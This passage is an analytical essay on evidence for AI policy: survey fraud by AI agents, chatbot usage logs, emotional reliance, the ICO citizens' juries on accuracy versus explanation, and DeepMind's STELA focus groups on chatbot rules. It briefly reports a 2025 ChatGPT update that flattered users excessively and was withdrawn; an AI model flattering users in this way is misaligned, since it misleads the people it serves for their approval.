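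Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue, in a letter that *PNAS* rejected, that Westwood overstates the danger from AI. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They still accept that contamination of online surveys is "real and substantial".

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method does it reliably. According to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), Mercer tested attention checks, an automated screening service and matching respondents to voter records on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults. AI agents have since become good at filling in forms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling respondents explicitly what AI use is allowed, recording their keystrokes and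 adding open-ended attention checks. These steps may deter someone who pastes questions into a chatbot, but they are unlikely to stop a determined fraudster for long.

Fake participants have a much harder time getting through an hour-long video call than a survey. This gives small interview studies a modest advantage that few people would have thought worth mentioning in 2020.

### What usage logs leave out

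Logs avoid most of these problems because nobody has to answer a question. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort more than a million ChatGPT conversations by topic, without anyone reading them. They report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Of the messages they classified, 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. No survey could measure this as precisely, because few people could say what share of their own messages were about their relationships.

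Behavioural data are precise only about the people they include. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, and users who gave their age as under 18. They had good privacy reasons for both exclusions. But people who opt out may be the ones who discuss the most private matters, and teenagers are the group that worries regulators most.

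People who never use a chatbot don't appear in its logs. Even for users, the logs record the questions the chatbot refused to answer but not the ones people didn't ask because they expected a refusal. The young people who complained in interviews that safety restrictions cut off conversations about self-injury might have stopped raising the subject. If so, the company would see only a drop in conversations about self-injury.

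Logs are also hard to interpret. If a user leaves after two messages, she may have found what she needed or given up. Jetten and Haslam argue in *Not by Behaviour Alone* that researchers can rarely tell what a piece of behaviour means without also asking people about it. They are arguing against psychologists who want their field to concentrate on behaviour.

The most serious mistake with behavioural data is to assume that people approve of what they do. If two people each talk to an AI companion for three hours a night, their logs could look identical even if one is happy and the other wishes she could stop. A company that counted both as satisfied customers would have a reason to make its product harder to leave.

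OpenAI made an error of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a trial with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the trial data, then withdrew the update within days. The few testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than behavioural data from a much larger group, because the data measured whether users were pleased and the testers had noticed why. One case doesn't show that testers are usually right, since companies probably overrule many such worries without any harm and nobody writes about those cases.

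### When researchers compared methods directly

Ward, Bertrand and Brown (1991), in *The Comparability of Focus Group and Survey Results*, compared focus groups with surveys on the same topics in three studies. Two followed up women who had been sterilised, in Guatemala and Zaire, and the third was about attitudes to vasectomy in Honduras. The two methods gave similar results on 88% of the variables, and in half the cases the focus groups added detail.

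This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only focus groups, but the finding has limits. Ward and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the kinds of variable that suit focus groups, so it doesn't cover exact percentages. About one variable in eight came out differently, and someone writing rules from focus groups alone couldn't tell which. Both methods also depend on what people say. If people exaggerate their church attendance in both a survey and a focus group, the results will agree but be wrong.

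When the methods disagree, the setting sometimes explains why. *The Use of Focus Groups in Social and Behavioural Research* describes an Indonesian study in which group discussions suggested that people knew a lot about abortion and a survey suggested they knew little. The researchers thought the groups were probably closer to the truth. Neighbours usually watched the survey interviews, whereas the groups met away from home among strangers. An employer who surveys staff about unauthorised AI use through their work accounts has a similar problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve.

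*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment on the two methods. The researchers assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, either to one of 40 focus groups (310 men) or to an individual interview (40 men) (FHI 360, *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*). The same woman ran every session and asked the same 13 questions about health.

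One question asked for the most common health problems among African Americans in the city. The 40 men interviewed alone named 31 different problems, and the 310 men in the 40 focus groups named 32, out of 36 across both formats. For a company that wants to know the range of complaints about a chatbot, this is a reason to prefer interviews, which produced almost as long a list with far fewer people.

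The result seems to favour focus groups on sensitive matters. The researchers counted ten kinds of unprompted personal disclosure, and all ten came up more often in the groups than in the interviews, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Mental illness came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. FHI 360 suggests that one man's openness may have encouraged the others.

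That may be true, but these are counts per session, and a group had nearly eight men in it. In the interviews, six men in 40, or 15%, brought up mental illness. If each man in the groups had been just as likely to do so, independently of the others, it should have come up in about 29 of the 40 groups:

40 × (1 − 0.85^7.75) ≈ 29

Mental illness came up 15 times. Each man was therefore probably less likely to mention it in a group than alone, perhaps only because he had less time to talk. A researcher who pays by the session may still do better with groups, but the experiment doesn't show that men open up more in groups. The interviewer was white, which may have made a private conversation with her harder than a discussion among several black men, so the interviews might have looked better still with another interviewer.

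### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance on chatbots is a useful test case because researchers have studied it through testimony, surveys, logs and a randomised trial.

| Evidence | Who or what the researchers counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony (Ajmani and colleagues) | 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis | Respondents feared being judged or burdening others |
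| Survey (Varadarajan and colleagues) | 202 adults with recent mental health problems who used chatbots for support | 62.4% didn't want to burden or worry another person |
| Logs (Chatterji and colleagues) | More than a million ChatGPT conversations | 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection |
| Randomised trial (Fang and colleagues) | 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks | People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it |

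People give the same reasons for doing this in the testimony and in the survey, and the survey also shows that most people of this kind cite not wanting to burden others. The logs can't confirm that reason, because few users explain to a chatbot why they didn't call a friend.

Emotional reliance can seem widespread in the testimonies and negligible in the usage data, where 1.9% of messages are about relationships. Much of the difference arises because the testimonies come from people, while the 1.9% is a share of messages. At 18 billion messages a week, 1.9% is about 340 million messages. If everyone who wrote about their relationships in a given week sent five such messages, which is only a guess, that would be 68 million people, or nearly 10% of users. At 20 messages each, it would be about 2.4% of users, so the topic count alone isn't enough to determine how many people are involved.

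Usage data can also miss emotional reliance because of how requests are classified. Someone who asks for help with a text message to an estranged brother may be relying on the chatbot for emotional support, but a classifier could reasonably label the request as writing. ChatGPT's logs also don't show how people use dedicated companion apps.

Recruitment explains most of the remaining difference between interview findings and survey or behavioural data. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search over three million conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Interviewers who recruit in forums about AI companions are likely to meet these users. Their interviews can describe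 the group well, whereas a company can learn almost nothing about it from the average over all users.

None of this shows whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report on the trial that Phang and colleagues also describe, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Because the assignment was random, the type of conversation probably caused these differences, unless they arose by chance.

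The more famous result is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The trial is no better than a survey at showing that heavier use caused this, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonely and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. An interviewer could have asked about that, though the answer would have been one person's view of the cause. The trial also had no group that went without the chatbot, and it used questionnaires to measure loneliness and dependence, which have the usual problems of self-report.

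A company considering a nightly time limit on its chatbot would learn more from a trial that imposed the limit on a random half of its heavy users. Logs would show whether those users used the chatbot less, but not whether they had moved to a competitor's. The company would still have to ask them whether they were better off and whether they were glad of the limit or resented it.

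## Did a British study of 36 people hold up in larger samples?

In 2019 two British public bodies asked 36 people how much explanations of AI decisions matter, and used the answers in official guidance. Other researchers later asked larger samples much the same question.

As in the British study's main finding, people in the larger samples put more weight on accuracy, relative to explanation, in medicine than in hiring or criminal justice. But the difference was far smaller in the larger sample whose question was closest to the original, and much of the guidance concerns matters that none of these studies tested.

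### Why the regulator chose juries

In April 2018 the British government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Little research existed on what explanations people wanted, so the two bodies did their own, called Project ExplAIn.

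The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes surveys and focus groups as efficient ways to gauge opinion quickly, but less useful for a complex subject that people need to explore in depth. That seems right. Few people have ever had to choose between more accurate software and software that can give its reasons, so a survey would probably have collected many opinions that respondents made up on the spot. The organisers chose citizens' juries instead and accepted a much smaller sample.

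The process is unusually well documented, partly because van der Veer, Riste and colleagues published a study of it, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants, 18 for a jury in Manchester and 18 for one in Coventry. They matched the jurors to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match their comfort with fully automated decisions to the results of a national survey. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus expenses.

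On the first two days, each jury heard from four experts. One explained why accuracy and explanation can conflict, one covered the law, one argued for putting accuracy first and one argued for explanations. On the third and fourth days the jurors considered four uses of AI:

- diagnosing strokes
- shortlisting job applicants
- matching donated kidneys to patients
- choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution

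For each use, the jurors had to pick one of three imaginary systems. The first was right 75% of the time, and people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. The second was right 85% of the time, and people could learn which factors influenced its decisions but not how. The third was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation. The jurors discussed the systems in small groups and then voted anonymously. On the last day they answered general questions about AI decisions.

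| Use of AI | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the health scenarios, the jurors wanted a quick and correct decision, and some thought a patient could do little with an explanation. One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they thought rejected applicants could learn from feedback, and they doubted that any job had a single best candidate. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation might help an offender change, and they doubted that software could make such a complicated judgement on its own.

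### How firm the votes were

If the 36 jurors had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the most accurate system would run from 71% to 94% for stroke and from 14% to 41% for recruitment. Both intervals should be wider, because the jurors discussed the systems together before voting. But the same people voted on every scenario, so at least 22 of them chose the most accurate system for stroke and a different one for recruitment, which is a strong sign that the field mattered to these jurors.

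The two juries also agreed on health. The most accurate system won 31 of the 36 votes for stroke, so it must have won at least 13 of 18 in each city. For kidneys, it must have won at least 15 of 18 in each. This makes it unlikely that the result depended on which 18 people served on a jury. It could still have depended on the programme, because both juries had the same expert witnesses, materials and facilitators.

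Recruitment is the study's weak point. In Manchester the jurors split evenly among the three systems, six for each. In Coventry 14 of 18 chose the middle system, three chose the most accurate and one chose the fully explained. The combined figure of 56% for the middle system is far from the result in either jury. If the ICO had held only one jury, it would have found either a clear preference for compromise, in Coventry, or no agreement, in Manchester.

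If the cities held the same views and every juror voted independently, a gap this wide would occur about 2% of the time. But the four scenarios gave four chances for such a gap, and the discussions before the vote could have widened it. The juries did agree that the most accurate system wasn't the favourite for recruitment.

Even that may partly reflect how the organisers recruited the jurors. Thirty-two of the 36 came through a job website, and people who have recently looked for work may care more than most about why employers turn them down.

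Some jurors who voted for the most accurate system still valued explanations. For kidney matching, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanation, yet 13 of the 36 considered it very or fairly important for the individual to receive one. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as ambivalence and argues that they "might be otherwise" with additional measures and other forms of explanation. The kidney responses support McGrath's reading and shouldn't be summarized as showing that patients don't need explanations.

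### What the organisers admitted

The study's most serious limit is that it forced jurors to choose between accuracy and explanation. The ICO and the Turing Institute knew that some experts consider this conflict artificial, because there are ways to explain even highly accurate systems, but they imposed the choice to find out how much jurors valued explanations. That is a reasonable way to measure priorities, and leaving the choice out also causes problems. In a survey of 170 doctors that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

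The jury votes don't show that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanations, because the jurors were required to pick one. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute held three roundtables with 57 participants, one for data scientists and researchers, one for senior executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Some of the executives thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, and that cost was more often the obstacle. If they were right, many hospitals could have both accuracy and explanations, and the jury votes wouldn't justify leaving the explanations out.

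The accuracy figures were also invented. Van der Veer and colleagues say the organisers chose them to offer clear choices, not necessarily to match real systems. Someone who would give up an explanation to cut errors from 25 in 100 to 5 in 100 might not give it up to cut them from 7 to 5.

Two other limits could have pushed the health votes towards accuracy. First, the ICO concedes that its wording may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some roundtable participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. Second, the witnesses differed between scenarios. For the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather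 than be subject to them. A patient whose life depends on a good match is a powerful advocate for accuracy, but jurors did not hear from a rejected job applicant, who might have argued as powerfully for explanations.

### How "context" entered the guidance

The ICO and the Turing Institute concluded that "context matters", and suggested seven features of a decision that might explain the votes, including its urgency, its impact and whether the person can change the outcome. The ICO's published guidance, *What are the contextual factors?*, lists five factors: the domain (the field in which an organisation uses the AI), the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO credits them to its own research, "particularly with members of the public".

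The juries' four scenarios can show that something about the setting matters, but they are too few to separate the effects of five factors. Stroke diagnosis is medical, urgent and life-threatening, and it uses scientific data, so the votes can't show which of these made the jurors favour accuracy. The point about audience comes more from the roundtables, where participants suggested that a doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does.

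The guidance also uses context for a different purpose, to help organisations decide which kinds of explanation to put first. The jurors were mostly deciding whether an explanation was worth a loss of accuracy. Their votes offer little help with the guidance's question, because nobody asked them about the content, format or timing of explanations, as the ICO had noted in its interim report. Nor did the votes for an unexplained system in health become permission to use one. In the consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), the ICO wrote that data protection law expects organisations to explain AI-assisted decisions of every type, if they involve personal data.

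The guidance's advice to consider urgency and audience is still sensible, and the ICO and the Turing Institute also had legal and technical expertise to draw on. But an organisation that follows the advice on types of explanation is relying mostly on that expertise rather than on the views of 36 members of the public.

The ICO and the Turing Institute published the final version in May 2020 as a best-practice document, according to the ICO's *Reflecting on the first year*. It has never been a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, but still listed it among its AI guidance in June 2026. New regulations require the ICO to prepare a stronger document, a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), a law firm briefing. In June 2026 the ICO said it would work on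 the code during 2026/27.

### Seven larger studies that seem to disagree

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants wanted explanations when these involved no trade-off, especially where the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. If explanations made the AI less accurate, participants tended to prefer accuracy, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce.

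This is hard to reconcile with the criminal-justice vote. Whether someone faces prosecution is a high-stakes decision, yet 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation.

But the two main studies that made people trade accuracy against explanations, 3B and 3C, didn't include criminal justice. Their five cases were allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving seats to standby passengers. An earlier study without a trade-off included parole, and participants rated explanations there as extremely important. Nussberger and colleagues also varied the stakes within each case, such as a mild flu versus a deadly one, whereas the jurors compared different fields. People could want more accuracy as a flu gets deadlier and still want explanations more in court than in hospital.

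The effect of stakes was also tiny. In Study 3B, 112 people saw every version of each case, and high stakes moved their answers towards accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In Study 3C, 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the effect fell to 0.06. At that size, a random person from the high-stakes group would lean further towards accuracy than one from the low-stakes group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if stakes made no difference. Scarcity had an even smaller effect.

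Even the overall preference for accuracy is hard to interpret. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". An AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself, so it's surprising that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the accuracy side of neutral. The least accurate system the juries considered was still right three times out of four, so their question was more realistic. These seven studies are good evidence that people value explanations and will give up some explainability for accuracy, but they hardly test the juries' comparison between fields.

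### A closer repeat with 468 people

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), came much closer to repeating the juries' question. They recruited 468 people online, about two-thirds of them in Britain, and offered them systems with the same three levels of accuracy and explanation. Each participant considered one field: medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The criminal-justice scenario was again about choosing offenders for rehabilitation, but the medical one was new and used eye scans to predict who would develop a retinal disease.

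The odds of favouring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Approximate shares, calculated from the paper's regression results, are easier to compare with the juries.

| Field | Jurors who chose the 95% accurate system | Participants who did so in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 86% (stroke), 92% (kidneys) | about 43% |
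| Hiring | 25% | about 29% |
| Criminal justice | 22% | about 31% |
| Credit scoring | not included | about 29% |

The figures outside medicine are close, which is impressive for a sample of 36. In medicine, the share in the larger sample is about half as high, and most participants chose a system that gave at least a partial explanation. The gap between medicine and the other fields shrank from more than 60 percentage points to between 12 and 14. Even this smaller gap is not beyond doubt, because if the field made no difference, chance alone would produce differences this large nearly 3% of the time.

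Several things could explain the lower figure in medicine. Predicting an eye disease is less urgent than diagnosing a stroke, so there is more time for an explanation. The jurors also compared all four fields, while each of Hunsicker and colleagues' participants saw only one. In Nussberger and colleagues' studies, the effect of stakes halved when participants could not compare every version, and something similar may have happened here.

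The jurors may have answered differently because they had five days to learn about the subject, while the online participants took about seven minutes. The difference therefore doesn't prove the juries wrong. But if learning about AI made people favour accuracy in general, the jurors should also have favoured it more than the online participants did in hiring and criminal justice, and they favoured it slightly less. This suggests that something particular to the health scenarios mattered, such as their urgency or the patient who spoke to the jurors. A third jury with different witnesses could help settle this.

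Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if participants read how often each system was right or how often it was wrong. The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose, although those who read about accuracy trusted their chosen system more. This is mildly reassuring about the juries, but it doesn't fully answer the roundtable participants' worry, because reading that a system makes errors in 5% of cases is different from imagining that your case is one of them.

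### Which parts held

The claim that people's priorities depend on the field has held up best. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 777 Americans to a scenario about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages, and asked them to weigh fairness, privacy, security and accuracy against one another. The participants' preferences depended heavily on the scenario. The study didn't cover explanations, so it supports the general claim that context matters but not the juries' ranking of fields.

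The large majority for unexplained AI in medicine has not held up as an estimate of what the wider public wants. Van der Veer and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider different rules for different fields instead of a universal right to an explanation. Later evidence supports different rules, but not a rule that lets hospitals skip explanations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which accuracy mattered more to patients than any other feature of medical AI. But *Position* (2026) reports that most Americans in another survey preferred the system that reasoned more like a human when two systems were equally accurate, both for allocating medical care and for deciding on bail. Patients may want accuracy first and an explanation as well.

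The Coventry participants' preference for a compromise in recruitment hasn't reappeared either. Only about a third of Hunsicker and colleagues' participants chose the middle system across the four fields combined, so a large majority for it in hiring is unlikely. The ICO has since commissioned research on public perceptions of automated recruitment, which was published in 2025 and is mentioned in its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026).

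None of these studies tested whether people would still give up explanations for a small gain in accuracy, or what people want after an AI has wrongly turned them down. The separate effect of each of the guidance's five factors is also untested. All the evidence on trading accuracy for explanation comes from what people say they would choose, and Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, gives a reason to worry about relying on that. In experiments on lending, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. These participants were using the AI, not subject to its decisions, so the result doesn't show what borrowers want, but it does suggest that some lenders won't look at an explanation unless a rule makes them.

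The ICO could fill some of these gaps while it prepares the new code. An online experiment could test the reasons the jurors gave by taking a single medical decision and varying its urgency, the difference in accuracy and whether the patient could act on the explanation. The experiment would be a small expense compared with the harm of getting a statutory code wrong.

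## Can the views of a few dozen people show how an AI ought to behave?

The ICO's juries showed which systems 36 people would choose, but the ICO still had to decide what organisations ought to do. A company writing rules for a chatbot faces the same problem. Suppose it asks nine Latino Americans how the chatbot should refer to undocumented immigrants, hears that "illegal aliens" is insulting, and bans the phrase.

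The nine people have told the company what they value and why. They may also have given the people who live with the rule a reason to accept it as legitimately made. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a separate aim from alignment, because an AI can pursue its objectives well even if nobody had the right to set them.

Information is adequate if it is accurate and covers the considerations that matter for the rule. Nine people can provide such information, even if the company found them through a friend. To give the rule standing, the people it affects need a fair chance to take part or be represented, and their answers need to have some influence on the outcome. Nine people whom the company picked and was free to ignore give the rule almost no standing, however well they explained their views. Citizens chosen by lottery and given a binding vote, on the other hand,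 might adopt a rule that has excellent standing but rests on a factual mistake.

### How STELA turned conversations into rules

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get chatbot rules from communities that AI developers rarely consult. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they ran eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants. Each group had four to six members from one community, who varied in age, income and region. An outside company recruited the participants, who each received $150.

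The participants judged written conversations and never used a chatbot. Experts on hateful speech first listed themes for each community, such as hints that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then had a language model generate hundreds of conversations per theme by playing both a hostile user and a chatbot, and picked six to ten for each session. They chose borderline cases because these would start a discussion and spare participants the worst material. Before the session, participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale. They then discussed it with a moderator and rated it again anonymously.

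In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot rules the user out because of their five years as a software engineer. A participant worried that such a quick verdict could put someone off higher education. In another, the chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct", but said it ignored that states "don't provide the same services to black schools".

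Two of the researchers took notes and wrote rules based on the participants' comments, and the participants didn't vote on them. For example, a remark that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. The two researchers kept rules that only one of them had noted. After merging similar rules from different sessions, they had 38, and four experts checked that these matched what participants had said. A further review found some tensions between the rules and legal standards, human rights and safety practice, but the researchers left the rules unchanged because they wanted to record the participants' preferences rather than the experts'.

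### How the rules differed from the developers' own

Bergman and colleagues sorted the 38 rules into categories and did the same for three sets written by developers: Anthropic's 2023 rules for its chatbot Claude, Google DeepMind's rules for its research chatbot Sparrow, and Meta's rules for Llama 2. A rule could fall into more than one category, and the table gives each category's share of all the labels in a set.

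| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that developers' rules tend to reflect the developers' own perspectives and needs, while the participants wanted impartial, accurate answers with enough context. The conclusion about participants is well supported. The comparison with developers is weaker, because participants could only react to what the researchers showed them. *CALMA* (2025) points out that the researchers selected the conversations and had fixed the themes beforehand. They did ask the first group from each community what was missing, and used the answers when choosing conversations for the second. But a focus group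 that isn't shown a request for help with a weapon is unlikely to produce a rule about weapons. The small share of rules about harm therefore isn't evidence that these communities worry less about harm than Meta does.

The zero for impartiality in Claude's rules also depends on how the researchers labelled the rules. They put a STELA rule against prejudice towards ethnic groups under "impartial", but put the passages in Claude's rules on equal treatment and freedom from discrimination under human rights. The two sets of rules are probably more similar than they look in the table.

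The study also cannot show that marginalised people want impartiality more than others do, because it had no comparison group. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose accounts of their own lives are often dismissed may be especially keen on impartiality, though they call this conjecture. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that a larger exercise Anthropic took part in, with about 1,000 Americans, also produced principles that stressed objectivity and impartiality more than the company's own did. This makes the study's finding that participants wanted impartiality more credible, but it makes it less likely that they wanted it because their accounts are often dismissed.

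Differences between the four communities are too small to rely on. The paper states that the African American groups produced more rules about helpfulness and humility than the others, but its own count lists five helpfulness rules from those groups, the same number as from the Latino groups and fewer than the eight from the Southeast Asian groups.

The researchers make modest claims for the method. They call it a valuable way to draw out views that people haven't put into words, and don't claim that the list is complete. They leave open whether rules made this way reduce harm better than developers' rules. They report no product that adopted any of the 38 rules, and leave how to use them to future work. Other researchers have built on the method, though. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), for example, combines community and expert judgement to test health chatbots.

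### From "they want it" to "the AI should do it"

All four communities wanted the chatbot to back up factual statements with reliable citations or links. To get from there to a duty for the chatbot, a rule-writer needs at least four premises:

1. The participants really want the chatbot to cite sources.
2. The other people whom the rule affects want this too, or have no good objection.
3. The rule would give people what they hope to get from it.
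4. The chatbot ought to do what the people it affects want, at least on this matter.

The study supports the first premise well. Participants complained repeatedly about unsupported answers, and one said, "It's not saying why." Other wishes may be less settled. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral preferences change over time. A wish for sources is probably more stable than an opinion on a dilemma someone first encountered in a focus group.

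Forty-four people can't establish the second premise, for the reasons that apply to any small purposive sample. Larger samples don't fully settle it either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from about 1,500 people, and found that almost everyone seems to want truthfulness but that people disagree about what makes something true. A rule requiring "reliable" sources could win nearly everyone's support because it doesn't specify which sources are reliable, so one user might have a health agency in mind and another a preacher.

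The third premise is a prediction, and people wanting an outcome is not evidence that a rule will bring it about. Participants wanted to be able to check the answers, but a chatbot could follow the rule by linking to pages that don't support what it wrote. That would leave users worse off if they trusted the links without opening them. Developers can test for this without a focus group. One way to avoid the problem is to ask people about goals instead of rules. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans which outcomes a chatbot should seek or avoid in conversations about mental health, and which values should limit how it pursues them. Experts can then work out which rules would achieve those outcomes.

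The fourth premise is a moral claim, so no number of interviews can prove it. It does no harm when applied to citations, but it fails elsewhere. In the position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people say they want honesty and then reward flattery, and that even consistent preferences can damage a society. They want AI to meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and preferences to decide only what those standards leave open. A fair procedure wouldn't reassure them, because people with bad values can fairly agree on a bad rule. Bergman and colleagues themselves accept that people "do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences".

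A weaker version of the premise is more defensible. If people want something from an AI, that is a reason to provide it, but other reasons can outweigh it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes roughly this view, calling preferences relevant evidence but not the final standard. This is enough to justify banning the term "illegal aliens", since the chatbot can easily use another term and nobody loses much. It isn't enough to decide whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's secret from worried parents. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, treat alignment as dealing fairly with people's claims, and a focus group of teenagers would leave out the parents' claims.

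### Should experts decide instead?

If people's wishes aren't the final standard, a company might do better to ask moral philosophers. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare relying on philosophers with letting the people affected decide, and find problems with both.

Defenders of democratic input can argue that it leads to better rules because people know their own interests and because groups judge better than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the second argument a mathematical basis. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 45 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

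Focus groups fit these assumptions badly. If the 45 people sit in nine groups of five, and each group ends up agreeing, there are in effect only nine votes, and the figure falls to 73%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they share a prejudice, the majority of 45 independent voters will be wrong about 91% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts can use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that a moral question has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for consulting the public, that nobody can be sure of the answer.

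The other argument for democratic input concerns coercion. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes somebody else's values on its user. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument is more promising than one about authority, but it needs four further claims:

- that an AI's rules can really coerce people
- that such coercion would be unjustified
- that a democratic process would justify it
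- that a company relying on experts couldn't avoid it

They doubt all four. The user isn't coerced if she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, so a regulator could prevent much of the coercion by keeping a variety of AI systems available. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) reply in *Democratic AI is Possible* that switching is often hard, especially when a company has built the AI into a device or service. Democratic processes also need rules of their own, such as equal votes, which some people may reject. The values everybody agrees on may be too thin to determine what an AI should do.

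These arguments give a small focus group little authority. Even if democratic input can justify coercion, it does so by giving the people affected a say, and 44 participants leave out almost everyone who uses the chatbot. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests looking for that authority in the law, which in a democracy comes from a process that is at least meant to be open and accountable.

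One weakness in the case for experts is that they disagree. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that no list of values exists that all moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would accept. Someone has to choose the experts, and that choice may determine the answer. In practice, the alternative to a focus group has often been less impressive than a panel of philosophers. *Desired behaviors*, a review of the alignment literature, quotes Anthropic researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria in 2021 partly because the words are "simple and memorable". Asking 44 people to explain what bothers them about a chatbot's answers seems better than choosing criteria that way.

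Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input for at least some uses of AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes one such combination for AI in public spaces, in which residents decide on goals, limits and acceptable risks, and experts work within them. In such an arrangement, small groups are best used to raise considerations for whoever decides.

### What small groups can add

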